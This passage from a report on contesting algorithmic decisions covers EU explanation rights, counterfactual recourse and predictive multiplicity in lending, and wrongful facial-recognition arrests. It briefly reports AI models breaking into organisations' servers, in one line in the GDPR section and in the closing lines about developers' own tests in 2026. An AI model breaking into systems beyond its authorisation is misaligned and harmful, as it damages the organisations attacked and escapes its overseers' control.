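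AlgoSoc argues that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act matters only where a person has no such right under Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR. The Article 86 right is also against the deployer, so a loan applicant would have to ask the bank, which may not know how the agency's model works. That brings back part of the gap that the CJEU closed in OQ's case.

The right in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, although the start date is unclear. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The amended timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date and does not postpone the chapter containing Article 86.

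However, the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply to uses such as hiring and credit until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that its system cannot be high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the act's list of high-risk uses, which already exists. The act does not settle which is right. Even if the applicant is right, the bank may struggle to explain its decision to her, because developers' duty to give deployers the information they need to interpret a system's output has also been postponed.

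### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate package. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the changes would turn Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi fears that automated decisions would then become the default in areas such as employment and credit.

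Another change would let companies refuse or charge for access requests that abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data", as Mondaq quotes the proposal. Some people do send requests only to put pressure on companies. But the student wants her data to get a phone contract, and an agency might call that a different purpose. The CJEU has held that the right to information about an automated decision is mainly meant to help people contest it, which should defeat that argument unless legislators change the rule.

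EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states' first compromise draft dropped the change to Article 22. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the member states agreed a negotiating position in October 2026 and that the European Parliament should have its own by February. Negotiations on the final text can start only after that, so Articles 15 and 22 still apply as they stand.

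### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally give a lender 30 days to respond to a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It cannot just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender used a credit score from an agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it.

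If the student had applied for a loan in Ohio, her letter might list "delinquent credit obligations", "length of residence" and "length of credit history". She would learn about the unpaid bill whether a person or a model had refused her, even if she didn't know to ask the agency. That is an advantage over the GDPR. Someone in Leipzig whose loan officer considered the score along with other things may get no reasons unless Article 86 applies.

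American law requires less detailed reasons, though. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The lender also doesn't have to tell her that she would have passed without the bill. She can dispute errors in her credit file, but neither statute entitles her to have a person reconsider the refusal.

The best rule would combine the two by requiring an automatic letter that tells her what would have changed the result. American lenders have sent reasons for refusals for decades, and have used scoring models for much of that time, so explaining a refusal is probably not too expensive.

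### Who these rights leave out

A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi gains little from these rulings. If the car's cameras recorded her in Europe and she is identifiable, she could request a copy of the footage under Article 15, which could be valuable evidence. But she probably has no right to an explanation of why the car failed to stop. Her lawyer might argue that the car made an automated decision that significantly affected her, and the CJEU reads "decision" broadly. The argument is weak, because the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions are mainly about software that evaluates personal characteristics, such as reliability or health, and the car only had to detect her.

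Someone attacked by a chatbot user is in a similar position. If the user discussed her by name, the chatbot company may hold personal data about her, and she could ask for it. The company would have to weigh her request against the user's privacy. It would not owe her an explanation of the chatbot's replies or of its own failure to call the police, because it made no automated decision about her.

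A company whose servers an AI model broke into has no rights under Articles 15 and 22, which protect only human beings.

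## A refused loan: changing the outcome or proving the decision wrong

After the CJEU's rulings on credit scores, a borrower in the EU can find out why an automated score counted against her. If she accepts the result, she wants to know what to change before she applies again. If she thinks the bank got it wrong, she needs evidence that will overturn the refusal. Machine-learning researchers have put far more work into advice on what to change than into evidence for challenging a decision.

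Take an invented applicant, Ruth, who earns £35,000, has two missed payments on her record and has lived at her address for three years. Her bank calculates a score like this:

Score = 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.6 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 1.5. Ruth scores 1.4 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so it turns her down.

### The smallest change that would have worked

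Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that companies explain a decision by stating what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. They call this a counterfactual explanation. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant who earns £30,000 that it would have lent to him if he earned £45,000. A company can give such an explanation without describing the inside of its model. Describing the inside is often infeasible, since even the small neural network in their experiments had 941 weights.

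To find a counterfactual, a computer looks for an altered set of facts, x′, that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the score that the altered facts would get, and y′ is the score she needs. The squared term shrinks as the altered facts approach the target, and d measures how far they are from the truth. The computer keeps raising λ, the weight on reaching the target, until the result is close enough. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that fact typically varies between people, then add up the results. Suppose the typical variation is £8,000 for income, one for missed payments and three for years at an address. Any score of 1.5 or more will do for Ruth, and these are some of the facts that would have got her there:

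| What would have been different | Score | Distance | Could Ruth do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 1.7 | 2.0 | No, they are in the past |
| One missed payment and an income of £45,000 | 1.5 | 2.3 | No, for the same reason |
| An income of £60,000 | 1.5 | 3.1 | Perhaps |
| Thirteen years at her address | 1.5 | 3.3 | Only by waiting ten years |

The closest counterfactual is useless as advice, because she cannot go back and pay the bills on time. Wachter and colleagues found a similar problem when they predicted law students' grades. For both Black students among their five examples, the closest counterfactual with an average predicted grade included being white. The students cannot act on that, but it is good evidence that the predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part.

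Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, dealt with the problem of useless advice by restricting the search to things a person can do. Their kind of recourse assumes that the model stays fixed, and they look for the set of changes, a, that solves this problem:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) contains only the changes open to that person. People cannot change their age, and they can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Ruth cannot change her missed payments, and her years at the address grow only with time. If she wants the loan soon, she needs a 71% pay rise to £60,000, which gives 2.4 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5.

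Sometimes no permitted change works, and the calculation proves that the person has no recourse under the model. Suppose the bank stopped counting income above £50,000. The most Ruth could score this year would be 2.0 − 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.1, however much she earned. Even if the bank published the formula, she could not get the loan this year. A bank can run this check on a sample of customers before it adopts a model, which is probably the method's best use.

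### When the advice fails

The advice to Ruth treats her income, payment record and address as if each could change without affecting the others. Karimi and colleagues objected to this approach in 2021, as Huang and Grote describe. Ruth may be unable to earn £60,000 without moving to another city for a new job, which would reset her years at the address to zero. She would then score 2.4 − 1.2 + 0 = 1.2, and the bank would refuse her again. After the move, she would need to earn £67,500 to get the loan. Karimi and colleagues would model how one change causes others, then recommend the easiest action that still works once those other changes are counted.

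Wachter and colleagues knew that their method ignored these links, but argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They also thought it sensible to treat the facts as independent when someone uses a counterfactual to look for mistakes in her data. That is a fair defence of using counterfactuals to check a record, but a poor defence of using them to advise someone to change jobs.

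The advice can also go out of date. Suppose Ruth stays where she is and takes two years to reach £60,000. Under the original formula she would now score 2.4 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7. But the bank has since retrained its model, and the weight on income has fallen from 0.04 to 0.03. Her new score is 1.8 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the bank refuses her even though she did what it suggested.

According to Huang and Grote, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano base the philosophical case for recourse on people's need for predictable rules to plan their lives. Advice that lapses without warning defeats that purpose. Researchers have begun to ask how to share the burden of keeping advice valid, as in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026). A simple answer is for the bank to honour specific advice for a stated period, as a builder honours a written quote. The bank would then make some loans that its new model rates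 as too risky, but unlike Ruth, it knows when the model is about to change.

### Presuming that the bank may be wrong

All of this assumes that the refusal was correct, which contestation disputes. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways the bank could be wrong. If Ruth would have repaid the loan, the refusal is "normatively" incorrect, meaning that it fails the bank's own aim of lending to people who repay.

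But the bank cannot know whether Ruth will repay, so it works with probabilities and accepts some risk of error. Suppose it lends only to people with more than an 85% chance of repaying. A refusal is "epistemically" correct if Ruth's true chance, given the facts the bank considers, is no higher than that. The refusal can therefore be epistemically correct even if she would have repaid. It is epistemically wrong if the bank's model misjudges her chance and so puts her on the wrong side of the cut-off, or if the bank has the wrong facts about her.

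Both standards are the bank's own. Ruth does not have to show that an 85% cut-off is unfair, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave such objections, including discrimination, outside their framework. They expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation, where holding a bank to its own principles is a practical way to win. This works best when the bank wants to know about its errors. Huang and Grote doubt that it always will, because admitting an error can damage trust and lead to liability.

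The usual explanations give Ruth little basis for challenging her refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deliberately overcomplicated model on German credit data. It rejected one applicant for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted her for 1,382. Asking for more money should not make anyone a safer borrower, so the model is wrong somewhere. But the mistake could be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was right. They prove that two other popular explanation methods have the same weakness. Each can show that the model makes errors in cases similar to the applicant's without showing that it made one in her case.

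They argue that three kinds of evidence can do better: wrong facts about the applicant (incorrect feature values), equally good models that give different predictions for her (predictive multiplicity), and relevant facts the model didn't use (neglected overruling evidence).

### Wrong facts

Suppose both missed payments belong to another woman with the same name. Ruth's corrected score is 1.4 − 0 + 0.3 = 1.7, and the bank should have lent to her. This is the strongest of the three grounds, because the bank can dispute it only by questioning its own model. But if only one of the payments belongs to the other woman, Ruth scores 1.1 and the refusal stands. So she needs to see the record and find out whether correcting it would change the result. For this reason, Freiesleben and colleagues would let people test a limited number of alternative inputs.

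A counterfactual can hide the error. Ruth would have got the loan on £60,000, but if the bank tells her only that, she may spend years chasing a pay rise to make up for somebody else's debts. Several counterfactuals are true at once, and the bank chooses which to send. Huang and Grote adopt the term "explanation hacking" for the abuse of that choice. They also point out that a much easier way to catch a wrong record is to ask the applicant to confirm it.

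Banks have a reason to limit testing. If Ruth could see the score for any inputs she liked, she could enter an income of £36,000, get 0.54, and know that each extra £1,000 adds 0.04 to the score. Two more queries would give her the rest of the formula. But she only needs to know whether she would have passed with no missed payments, and a bank can answer yes or no without revealing much of the formula.

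### Equally accurate models that disagree

Now suppose the record is right, but the developer also built a model that was just as accurate on past loans, with weights of 0.05 for income, −0.25 for missed payments and 0.1 for years at the address. Ruth would score 1.75 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.55 and get the loan. Two equally accurate models can disagree about her because they can be wrong about different people. For example, each might misjudge 200 of the same 1,000 borrowers, but not the same 200.

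Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, gave this a formal definition. Let h₀ be the model the bank would normally use, R(h) the share of people that a model h gets wrong, and ε a small tolerance. The competing models are

S = {h ∈ H : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε}

where H is the type of model under consideration. The problem shows predictive multiplicity if at least one model h in S gives h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ) for some person i in the data. They measure how bad it is in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model gives a different prediction. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the bank switched to one particular competitor.

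Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the bank switched to another model whose error rate is at most ε higher. It cannot exceed 2R(h₀) + ε, where R(h₀) is the error rate of the bank's current model, because two models can disagree about a person only when one of them is wrong. If the current model is wrong about 20% of borrowers and ε is 1 percentage point, at most 41% of predictions could change.

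Marx and colleagues tested this on American data about whether defendants were rearrested. A model 1% less accurate than the best gave different predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected predictions for 44%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), by Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, also studied rearrest and reported ambiguity of 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people. It measured shifts in estimated risk instead of yes-or-no predictions, so its figures are not comparable with the 44%.

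More recent work suggests that such figures overstate the problem for most people. Ambiguity counts anyone for whom a single competing model gives a different prediction, even if thousands of others give the same one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that the severity depends on how far the models' predictions overlap, and may be far below the worst case. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that models with statistically indistinguishable performance still gave different predictions for the same patients, but that larger models' predictions differed less because they were more accurate. All the percentages above come from criminal justice, and the problem could be better or worse in lending.

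A better measure for Ruth is the conflict ratio that Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. The developer trains many models of similar accuracy and counts how many would approve her and how many would refuse. The ratio is the smaller group's share of the total, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. If 70 of 100 models would refuse Ruth and 30 would approve her, her ratio is 0.3.

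The way the developer trains those models affects how much disagreement it finds among them. Frohnapfel and colleagues created a dataset in which the right answer for half the people was a coin toss. They missed much of the disagreement when they trained 10,000 models on the same data, but came close to the true amount with just 200 models trained on random resamples. A bank that varied only its model's settings could therefore report too little disagreement.

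Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the chance of such a model being wrong about Ruth is at least as large as the conflict ratio. If the bank should refuse her, 30 of the 100 models are wrong, and if it should approve her, 70 are. Either way, a bank that picked one at random had at least a 30% chance of getting her case wrong. The argument assumes that the bank has no good reason to think its chosen model is better than the rest.

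I would not overturn the refusal on that basis, since 70 of the 100 models would also refuse her. A bank that approved everyone with one favourable model would lend to many people whom nearly all its models rate as bad risks. But a ratio of 0.3 is a good reason for a person to review the case, and a ratio near 0.5 means that the refusal depends on little more than the choice of model. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses methods that adjust models until they agree more. These methods would lower the ratio, but they would not necessarily make the answer about Ruth right.

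### Evidence the model left out

Suppose the record is correct and every model would refuse her, but Ruth's sister has offered to guarantee the loan. The bank's formula doesn't take guarantors into account. Of every 100 applicants with the same income, record and address history, say 70 repay, which is below the bank's 85% cut-off. If 40 of the 100 have a guarantor and 38 of those repay, the repayment rate for applicants who, like Ruth, have a guarantor is 95%. The refusal was right given her income, record and address history, but wrong once the guarantor is also considered.

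Freiesleben and colleagues justify this ground by the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof holds for a lender that approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but not for a more cautious one. Suppose 86 of 100 similar applicants would repay, and a bank lends to them all and makes 14 mistakes. Suppose it then learns that 50 of them have a 92% chance of repaying and the other 50 have an 80% chance, and so refuses the second group. Since 40 of those it refuses would have repaid, it now makes 44 mistakes. These cost the bank less than the original 14, because a default costs it much more than a lost customer, but they are worse for applicants. That is a reason to let applicants decide which extra facts to submit.

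### Who holds the proof

| Ground | What Ruth has | What she lacks | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | Statements showing that she paid her bills | The record the bank used, and the effect of correcting it | The bank or credit agency |
| Equally accurate models that disagree | Nothing | The training data and the competing models | The developer, or nobody until it trains them |
| Evidence left out | Her sister's guarantee | Repayment figures for similar borrowers with guarantors | The bank, if it kept them |

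Ruth is best placed to prove that the facts are wrong, since European law already lets her ask for her data. To show that models disagree about her, she depends entirely on other people. If the bank bought its model, it may not have the training data either. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that developers give deployers a tool for calculating the conflict ratio of each person they assess, while accepting that this goes beyond what the AI Act now requires of deployers. Ruth would also have to rely on the bank to pass the figure on.

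Freiesleben and colleagues think that she should get it directly, and they read the GDPR as arguably giving her a right to all three kinds of evidence, though the CJEU's rulings on credit scores do not yet go that far. They answer the complaint that all this would cost too much by saying that a company unable to support a challenge perhaps should not automate the decision. Training 200 models costs almost nothing for a formula with three inputs but could be expensive for a large model, and I think the expense is easier to justify for a mortgage than for a phone contract.

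*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), an analysis of 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries, has the best available figures on whether access to evidence matters. Among the disputes that had ended, claimants who got at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with one of 11 for those who got none.

Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and 11 is a small number. Stewart also coded borderline cases as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable allegations about the system. People with strong cases can usually do that, so some of the link between access and success comes from the coding. Six cases against online platforms failed despite access because an American statute shields platforms from liability. Stewart proposes letting people test a system with altered inputs before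 they sue, which is close to what Ruth needs.

### People harmed once

Algorithmic recourse does not help the woman hit by the robotaxi, because it assumes that she will face the same system again and can do better next time. A computer could find a counterfactual for her, such as that the car would have missed her if she had crossed three seconds later. Even if that is true, it does not heal her leg, and it makes her responsible for avoiding the company's failure.

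She can still contest the decisions that others make about the crash afterwards. The police may cite her for crossing on red, as they did in the Cruise case; an insurer may reject her claim; and the company may conclude that its car behaved correctly. Any of these decisions can rest on wrong facts or leave out evidence, such as footage from a second camera.

Disagreement between models helps her less. Her lawyer might find an equally accurate detection system that would have braked for her, but that system would have missed pedestrians whom the real one saw. To show that the car's design was defective, she would do better to find a system that was safer overall at a reasonable cost.

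Ruth could end up in the same position. If she wanted the loan to buy a particular house and the seller has since accepted another offer, a corrected score of 1.7 will not get her the house. She would need compensation, and to claim it she would have to prove that the missed payments were never hers and that the bank would have lent to her without them on her record.

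## People flagged by public authorities: what they need to contest a decision

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They accused him of stealing watches from a shop in 2018 and held him for thirty hours in an overcrowded, dirty cell. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him, says in its case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, that he was nowhere near the shop at the time.

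Ruth, the invented borrower, at least got a refusal from her bank and could ask for her data. By Williams's own account, the officers showed him a warrant but would not explain it. The next day detectives put a still from the shop's video in front of him, and he held it beside his face to show that it was a different man. He learned that software had picked him out when one of the detectives remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

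### How a lookalike became a suspect

Detroit police had sent a blurry still from the video to the Michigan State Police, whose software compared the face with stored photographs. It returned Williams's expired driving licence as a possible match. Detectives put his photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. The contractor had not been in the shop that day and knew the thief only from the same video. The ACLU says the detective who then applied for a warrant left out facts that would have shown the magistrate how unreliable the match and the line-up were.

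Face recognition software finds the stored photos that most resemble the face in a picture, whether or not the right person is among them. Suppose a state searches ten million photos with software that mistakes an innocent person for the suspect once in a million comparisons. The search will return about ten innocent people. If the suspect's photo is not in the database, everyone it returns is innocent. A witness who then picks one of them out of a line-up adds almost no evidence, because the software chose that person for resembling the suspect.

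A search examiner, a contractor, a detective and a magistrate were all involved between the software's output and Williams's arrest, but their involvement did not protect him because each relied on the step before.

As far as the public record shows, the software's makers gave Williams no explanation, apology or money. DataWorks Plus supplied the state police's system, which used recognition software from NEC and Rank One Computing. Williams got the police's report on the match only because he sued the city, its police chief and the detective, who had to hand over documents. None of the three companies was a defendant.

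The ACLU of Maryland found that in most known cases, the police had received a warning that a match is only a lead and arrested an innocent person anyway. A developer can reasonably blame the police for this misuse the first time. Once it knows that the misuse keeps happening, it is in much the same position as Tesla, whose engineers had foreseen that drivers would misuse Autopilot. The developer could, for example, make the software return no results when an image is too poor.

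### What the Detroit settlement changed

Williams at first wanted only an apology and a change of policy, according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). He got neither, so he sued in April 2021. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported, without admitting liability. The policy terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

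- Police may search for a face only when investigating violent crimes or first-degree home invasion, so a theft like the one at the watch shop would not qualify.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a match before a detective receives it.
- Police may not arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a match plus a line-up. They need other reliable evidence.
- They may not hold a line-up on the strength of a match alone, or show one to somebody who did not witness the crime.
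- The report on a match must include the original image, any edits to it and anything that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light. Police must attach it to any request for a warrant and send it to prosecutors if charges follow.
- The department had to audit arrests and warrants that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023.

The federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. The third rule matters most because it addresses how a match contaminates the line-up that follows.

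The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* reports that the disclosures go to detectives, courts and lawyers, not directly to the person arrested. If the audit finds an arrest made without independent evidence, the police must tell the prosecutor, who may tell the defence (ACLU, 2024). Someone released without charge may have no defence lawyer, and so might never hear about the finding. Williams also wanted the police to stop using facial recognition altogether, but they have not.

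### Angela Lipps

Detroit's rules do not bind other police forces. In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had used face recognition to link her to a bank fraud. She says she had never been to North Dakota, and her bank records show that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She spent about six months in jail, until December.

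*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that the police at first denied doing anything wrong. In March 2026 the police chief admitted that his department had made errors. He apologised to the community but not to Lipps, the woman who was arrested, because the investigation was still open. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but her lawyer says the city has never stated that she had no part in the fraud.

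Lipps sued the city and a detective in September 2026, seeking $10 million. She did not sue the software's developer, and none of the news reports mentions the developer offering her anything. By early December Fargo had asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

A Kentucky ruling may help her. Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed for cheque fraud after a false face recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed in November 2026, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that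 often shields American officials from such suits. Detroit's rule is stricter, because elsewhere a line-up like the one in Williams's case might count as corroboration.

Wrongful arrests of this kind are rare as far as anyone knows. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen in recent years. That count includes only people who learned that software was involved, and Williams learned this from a detective's passing remark.

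### What people need

Most people flagged by a public authority face a fine or the loss of a benefit, and few get a lawyer or news coverage. To learn what these people would need to contest a decision, researchers have mostly interviewed them.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes and whose knowledge of AI varied. The interviews concerned a system that Amsterdam designed but never put into service, in which a model would estimate the probability that a reported address was being illegally rented to holidaymakers. The researchers asked each person to imagine being flagged by the system and to explain what they would challenge, how, and with what information.

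The interviewees wanted information that helped them understand the result and act on it. They also wanted to discuss the result with an official or an outside adviser, get support from other people in the same position, and know who in the city was responsible for what. Even a clear explanatory letter would meet only the first of these wishes.

Nobody in that study had faced a real accusation. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* summarises a study, published in 2024, of people with first-hand experience of housing assistance. The researchers interviewed 44 people in cities in the north-eastern United States and villages in South India, including applicants, people who ran the schemes, and lawyers, social workers and charity workers who helped applicants. The study did not involve algorithms, because the researchers wanted to learn how people already challenge refusals before software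 makes it harder.

Applicants needed to know why they had been refused, but they also needed help. Some were afraid to complain, and others did not know the law. They often could not make a case that convinced officials, and in India officials might ignore them. Those who succeeded usually had someone who stayed with them throughout, reassured them, helped write the appeal and pressed officials to answer. Many American applicants did not know whom to call, while in India charity workers went from door to door.

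These studies and the arrests point to five needs:

1. **Notice.** A person has to know that an authority has flagged her, that software played a part, and that she can object. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a procedure, proposed by Lyons and colleagues, in which the authority gives notice of the decision and separate notice of the right to challenge it.
2. **The data used.** Seven Houston teachers and their union sued in 2014 over an algorithm that scored teachers' performance, and its developer refused to release the equations, source code and assumptions because they were trade secrets. As the University of Melbourne recounts, the teachers argued that they could not meaningfully challenge losing their jobs. The GDPR would give a European teacher a stronger claim to this information.
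3. **A person with the power to reverse the decision.** Williams's detectives apparently saw within minutes that he was the wrong man, but he stayed in custody.
4. **Time.** Some American housing applicants had a right to explain their circumstances before an authority refused them over a criminal record. After the harm has begun, the need is for speed. Lipps's bank records were the best possible evidence, since they showed that the police had the wrong facts, and she still spent months in jail.
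5. **Help.** The housing study suggests that this matters most to the people least able to find it. A system could offer to put everyone it flags in touch with an adviser, instead of printing a phone number at the foot of a letter.

The 2025 article on contestation as a practice adds that the organisation running the system should have to show that its decision was fair. In practice the burden often falls on the person contesting the decision, as when Osorio had to show that he was not at the bank.

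### Where the findings conflict

The most obvious conflict is over human involvement. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment in which 267 people read about a fictional loan decision. The researchers varied whether the process included an explanation, human oversight and a right to contest, and whether the loan was for a holiday or a home.

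| What the researchers varied | Effect on how fair people thought the process was |
|---|---|
| Explanation | People rated the information they got as fairer |
| Right to contest | People rated the procedure as fairer |
| Human oversight | No effect found |
| Holiday or home loan | No effect found |

Some participants thought that human oversight would make the process less consistent and more biased. By contrast, the people interviewed about Amsterdam's system wanted to talk to officials. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) starts from the finding that people generally prefer a human to review an algorithm's decision. In its online study, this preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. Lyons and colleagues think people expect a human reviewer to be easier to influence.

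These results conflict less than they seem to, because oversight of the first decision is different from review of an appeal, and someone could reasonably want only the second. The housing interviews also suggest that some applicants can influence officials more than others. A confident applicant may benefit from asking for a human reviewer, while one who struggles with the language or fears officials may do worse. An authority that offers human review without helping people use it could widen the gap between these applicants.

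The evidence on appeals is also mixed. The right to contest made the loan procedure seem fairer, but in an earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues, none of the appeal designs tested had this effect. Even in the loan experiment, people could still give low ratings to their chance to be heard and to influence the result.

Another difficulty is that the loan experiment measured how a process feels to someone reading about it, while the housing study examined what happened to people who went through one. An explanation can make a process feel fairer without making an appeal easier to win. An authority that judged its appeals system by satisfaction surveys could therefore raise its scores without correcting more mistakes.

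### What contests achieve

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people contest the use of AI. They found 87 candidate cases in a database of AI incidents, earlier research and the news, and kept 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. The cases range from welfare cuts and wrongful arrests to strikes and a campaign against a data centre. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half.

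Organisations resisted in six main ways. They often used several at once, so the totals from the researchers' coding overlap:

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the system as the right choice | 20 | Britain's prime minister called the 2020 exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Avoid scrutiny | 16 | Idaho called its formula for disabled people's care budgets a trade secret |
| Deny responsibility | 15 | Air Canada said its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" |
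| Deny the harm or play it down | 15 | Arkansas stressed that some people got more home care, when nearly half had lost a great deal |
| Restrict who can challenge the system, or where | 9 | São Paulo argued that data protection law did not cover face recognition in its metro |
| Concede a little, or slowly | At least 5 | Jordan adjusted its ranking of poor families for cash assistance but kept using it |

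In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false facial recognition match. Their chief blamed "poor investigative work". The officers' work was poor, but blaming them also drew attention away from why the technology kept producing plausible suspects who were innocent.

The outcomes overlap too:

| Outcome | Cases out of 43 |
|---|---|
| Restitution, such as restored benefits or corrected grades | 5 |
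| Compensation | 6 |
| Either of these | 7 |
| System withdrawn | 16 |
| System repaired | 5 |
| Change in policy or working practices | 15 |
| Only a symbolic response, or none | 6 |
| Still wholly or partly unresolved | 16 |

Contests helped the individuals affected in seven of the 43 cases (16%), close to the 15% of incidents that brought any remedy in the much larger sample that Xiao and colleagues studied. Contests led the organisation to change or withdraw the system, or reform its practices, in 30 cases, about four times as many.

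That comparison exaggerates the neglect of victims, since some campaigns, such as the one against the data centre, aimed to prevent harm and had nobody to compensate. The sample also favours disputes that reached the news or the courts, where organisations are under the most pressure, so ordinary complaints may well do worse. The coding is also imperfect, since the researchers count a case over wages at McDonald's towards compensation but describe it as still in progress.

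### Individual appeals and faulty systems

Critics object that an appeal corrects one decision and leaves a faulty system running. Suppose a city's software flags 10,000 households for benefit fraud, and 1,000 of them are innocent. If a tenth of the innocent households appeal and 60% of them win, the city corrects 60 mistakes and leaves 940, and the software makes all the same mistakes again the next year. If an out-of-date address register caused 500 of the errors, correcting the register would help those households without any of them having to appeal.

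Appeals can also help an organisation avoid reform. When Arkansas's algorithm cut disabled people's home care, the state adjusted individual plaintiffs' cases while resisting a wider audit. Some mistakes affect too many people for appeals to work. In 2020 an algorithm downgraded nearly 40% of A-level grades in Britain, and students had no process for appealing. Even with such a process, nobody could have reviewed that many grades before university places filled up. Protests led the government to switch to teachers' assessments within days, which it could do quickly because those assessments already existed.

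A better rule may not be enough either. When Detroit police arrested Woodruff, they already had a policy, according to Metro Times, that a facial recognition match was only a tip and could not be the sole basis for an arrest. Williams's lawsuit had been under way for almost two years by then.

Individual cases often reveal a system's faults, which is the best reply to the objection. In Arkansas, documents the state had to produce in a lawsuit showed that the algorithm ignored some medical conditions. The state replaced it in 2019, and a 2023 settlement added damages and a duty to explain future cuts in detail. In all seven of Pi and colleagues' cases that brought restitution or compensation, the organisation also changed the system or its practices. A contest can help others even when it fails the person who brought it. A judge threw out major parts of Woodruff's lawsuit, but Pi and colleagues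 think her case contributed to Detroit's reforms.

An authority can learn from appeals without waiting for a lawsuit. In the example of the 10,000 households, if an old address was the reason for 30 of the 60 successful appeals, the city could check every other flagged household for the same error and write to those affected. Detroit's audit works roughly like this, except that it reports to prosecutors and not to the people arrested.

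An organisation can promise reform and not deliver it. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace the care-budget formula it had called a trade secret and to improve people's appeal rights. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays, and the work was still unfinished in 2026. Someone whose care budget was wrong in 2018 needed a way to challenge it that year, even though the state had promised to replace the formula.

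People also need things that changing the system can't give them. Even if Fargo stopped using face recognition, Lipps would still be waiting for the city to say she had nothing to do with the fraud.

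## Organisations harmed during AI companies' own tests: who was told, and when

In 2026, AI models broke into several organisations that, unlike Lipps, did not know they had been harmed until the developer told them.

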